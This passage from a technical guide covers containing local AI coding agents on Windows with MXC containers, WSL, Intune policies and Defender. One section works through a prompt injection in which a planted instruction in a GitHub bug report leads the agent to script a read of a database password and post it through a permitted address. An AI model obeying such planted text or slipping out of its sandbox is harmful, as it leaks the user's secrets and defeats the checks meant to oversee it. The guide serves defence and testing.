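| Shell tool | Codex's own sandbox and a Git worktree | By default, commands can read most of Dana's files | A WSL container with a copy of the repository, and a review before changes return | Maintaining the image and making the build work on Linux |
| Document server | One process container that stays open for all documents | A hostile document can read or alter later ones | A micro-VM, or a new Windows Sandbox for each batch | Experimental software, or a slower start |
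| Publishing tool | A VBS-protected key, with Dana's approval for each release | Malware can get the wrong file signed | A key on the release server, which signs what it builds | Running the server, and no signing when it is unavailable |

The stronger version is most worthwhile for the document server. Dana expects hostile code there, and the server needs only one file, so running it in a virtual machine adds little inconvenience. The shell tool's stronger version disrupts daily work much more.

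### How the layers affect each other

Moving the shell tool into a WSL container puts a second kernel between hostile code and Dana's files, but Sysmon on the host no longer records the tool's processes. Dana can recover some of that information by having the harness log each command and by sending network traffic through a proxy on the host.

Docker uses such a proxy for its virtual-machine sandbox. The proxy handles web traffic and DNS lookups, and the network layer blocks UDP and ICMP. The proxy decrypts each request, applies the policy and encrypts the request again. It runs on the host, so an attacker who takes over the guest can't switch it off. But the proxy has access to every password the tool sends, so the company has to protect the proxy carefully.

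An App Control policy applies to the whole PC, so if it allows Python for the shell tool, it allows Python for the document server too, and it doesn't limit what Python does for either one. The containers therefore have to set different limits for the two tools. The document server's container has no access to Dana's Python folder. If the server starts PowerShell from the Windows system folder instead, PowerShell runs in the same container with the same few rights.

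An attack can also succeed even when the sandbox and the enclave both work correctly. Suppose a simpler publishing tool signed whatever it found at `C:\Work\website\release\update.exe`. A hostile package in the shell tool's container could replace that file without breaking any rule. When Dana next published an update, the enclave would sign the attacker's program.

### An attack through a permitted address

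Now suppose Dana wants the agent to read bug reports on GitHub. Dana allows the shell tool's container to connect to `api.github.com` and gives the tool an access key. Dana also forgets to remove the database password from the configuration.

1. The agent fetches a bug report. The stranger who wrote it has added an instruction to post the server configuration as a comment, supposedly to help with the diagnosis.
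2. The model follows the instruction and writes a short Python script.
3. The script opens the configuration. The policy allows reading, so the kernel returns a handle.
4. The script connects to `api.github.com`, which the policy also allows.
5. GitHub accepts the comment because Dana's key permits it. On a public repository, anyone can now read the password.

The container enforced its policy correctly at every step. App Control would have allowed `python.exe`, and a malware scanner probably wouldn't have flagged a script that reads a file and contacts GitHub. Defender's agent hooks might have caught the instruction in the report, but they can't be relied on to do so.

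Dana could replace the key with one that can only read reports. The script could then no longer post a comment as Dana, but the attacker could put a different GitHub key in the report. The script could use that key to send the configuration to the attacker's repository through the same permitted address. A rule that checks only the address can't block this upload without also blocking the requests that read reports.

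A proxy that decrypts the traffic could discard any key the tool supplies, add Dana's key itself and allow only requests that read reports from this repository. In a simpler design, the harness fetches the report and the container has no network access. The instruction would still reach the model, but the script couldn't post anything. The harness would also have to avoid offering another tool that posts to GitHub without a check.

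Human approval helps if Dana sees the comment's full text and destination before it goes out. Asking "Allow a connection to GitHub?" would be useless, since Dana has already decided to allow that. Even with the full text, Dana may still miss a password that the script has encoded. Microsoft recommends human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but warns that a person who approves every meaningful step is "still operating the system one click at a time". Dana should therefore reserve approval for actions such as public posts and releases. The harness should display the request and send exactly what Dana approved, because hostile tool code could show one message and send another.

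### Central management

A company with hundreds of developers can't rely on each of them to write a careful policy. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* describes a new agent containment policy that sets an upper limit on what agents using MXC may do. An administrator marks folders as denied, read-only or writable and decides whether agents may make loopback or external connections. The policy can cover every known agent that uses MXC or only one.

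Windows checks each container request against this ceiling. If the company made `C:\Deploy\config` read-only and Dana's harness requested write access, Windows would deny the request and return enough information for the agent to adjust. Millward reports that an agent can also explain which permission is missing and, where the product supports it, ask a user or administrator to act. An injected instruction could lead the agent to make a plausible request, so the administrator should check why the task needs the access.

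The ceiling doesn't narrow a generous policy that falls below it. It also has no effect on a harness that starts its tools without MXC, because that harness never requests a container from Windows. The first version covers only process containers, so moving the shell tool to a WSL container would put the tool outside the ceiling. Intune has separate controls for WSL containers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* that an administrator can disable the containers or allow images only from approved registries. Neither control determines which of Dana's folders a container may open.

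Intune has a software compliance policy that marks a PC as noncompliant if it finds an agent the company has forbidden. Conditional Access, a feature of Microsoft's identity service Entra, can then block the whole PC from company resources, even while the agent isn't running. In the preview, administrators can't select editor extensions, npm packages (the usual format for JavaScript tools) or standalone programs. This is a large gap, since developers often install command-line agents in one of those forms.

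Identity is another weak point. A process container's token still contains Dana's SID, so a company server may be unable to tell the agent's requests from Dana's. If the agent had its own Entra identity, the server could block it from making changes that Dana is allowed to make. In June, Microsoft described agent sessions with either a local or an Entra identity. In October, *Microsoft Execution Containers* still said only that Entra would "soon" help distinguish agents from people. It also said that companies would soon be able to manage local MXC containers through Agent 365, Microsoft's service for tracking and governing a company's agents.

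Announcements from Microsoft's Ignite conference in November made some of these features sound closer to release than they were. Microsoft wrote on 17 November that Intune was "rolling out" policies for MXC, but three days later Nair described them as a private preview, which only selected customers can use. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) advises administrators to leave private previews out of their deployment plans. The software compliance policy was further along, but KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* still listed it as a public preview on 5 December.

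| Feature | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| MXC process containers on Windows 11 | Generally available |
| WSL containers, with Intune controls | Generally available |
| A learning and permissive mode, for observing agents before enforcing limits | Generally available, according to Burgerhout |
| Defender's runtime protection for local agents | Generally available with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, according to Burgerhout |
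| Intune's software compliance policy | Public preview |
| Intune's agent containment policy | Private preview, according to Nair |
| Entra identities that separate local agents from users | Announced in October as coming soon |
| Management of local MXC containers through Agent 365 | Announced in October as coming soon |

Agent 365 could already help a company find some local agents, using information from Defender, Intune and Entra. Burgerhout notes that Microsoft's announcement doesn't explain how this discovery works or what counts as an agent, so a company should test it with the agents its developers use.

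Defender's runtime protection also needs Defender Antivirus to run in active mode, according to *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* (Nair, 2026). A company that uses another product as its main antivirus may not meet that condition.

The features also cover different agents. Intune's containment policy initially covers GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Burgerhout's list for Defender includes Copilot CLI and Claude Code but not Codex CLI. Codex's MXC option also needs checking, because it was off by default in September and the ceiling can't restrict a sandbox that doesn't use MXC.

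### Tests before deployment

Dana should run these tests through the real harness, because a command typed into an ordinary terminal may not run in the sandbox. The tests are worth repeating after each update to Windows, MXC or the harness.

1. **Refused write.** Have the tool change `index.html` and then the production configuration. The first change should succeed and the second should fail. If both fail, the sandbox may simply be broken. Dana should also try to create a file in `.git\hooks`.
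2. **Refused connection.** Have the tool contact a test server that Dana controls, with a program that ignores proxy settings, such as `curl.exe --noproxy "*"`. Dana should try both IPv4 and IPv6 and check the server's log, since an error message on the PC doesn't prove that no data arrived.
3. **Child process.** Have the tool start PowerShell, have PowerShell start Python, and repeat the forbidden write and connection from Python. Then end the task while Python is still running, and check that Python stops too.
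4. **Leftover permissions.** Save the output of `icacls C:\Work\website`, which lists the folder's ACL, before and after a task. Dana should repeat this after killing MXC halfway through and starting it again. Some versions of MXC don't change ACLs, so Dana should also start a container with the same name and a policy that omits the folder, and confirm that the tool can't open it.
5. **Sandbox failure.** Stop the sandbox from starting, for example by temporarily renaming its launcher, and ask the agent to create `marker.txt` in the repository. The harness should report an error, and the file shouldn't exist. If it does, the harness has run the command without the sandbox or switched to a different one.
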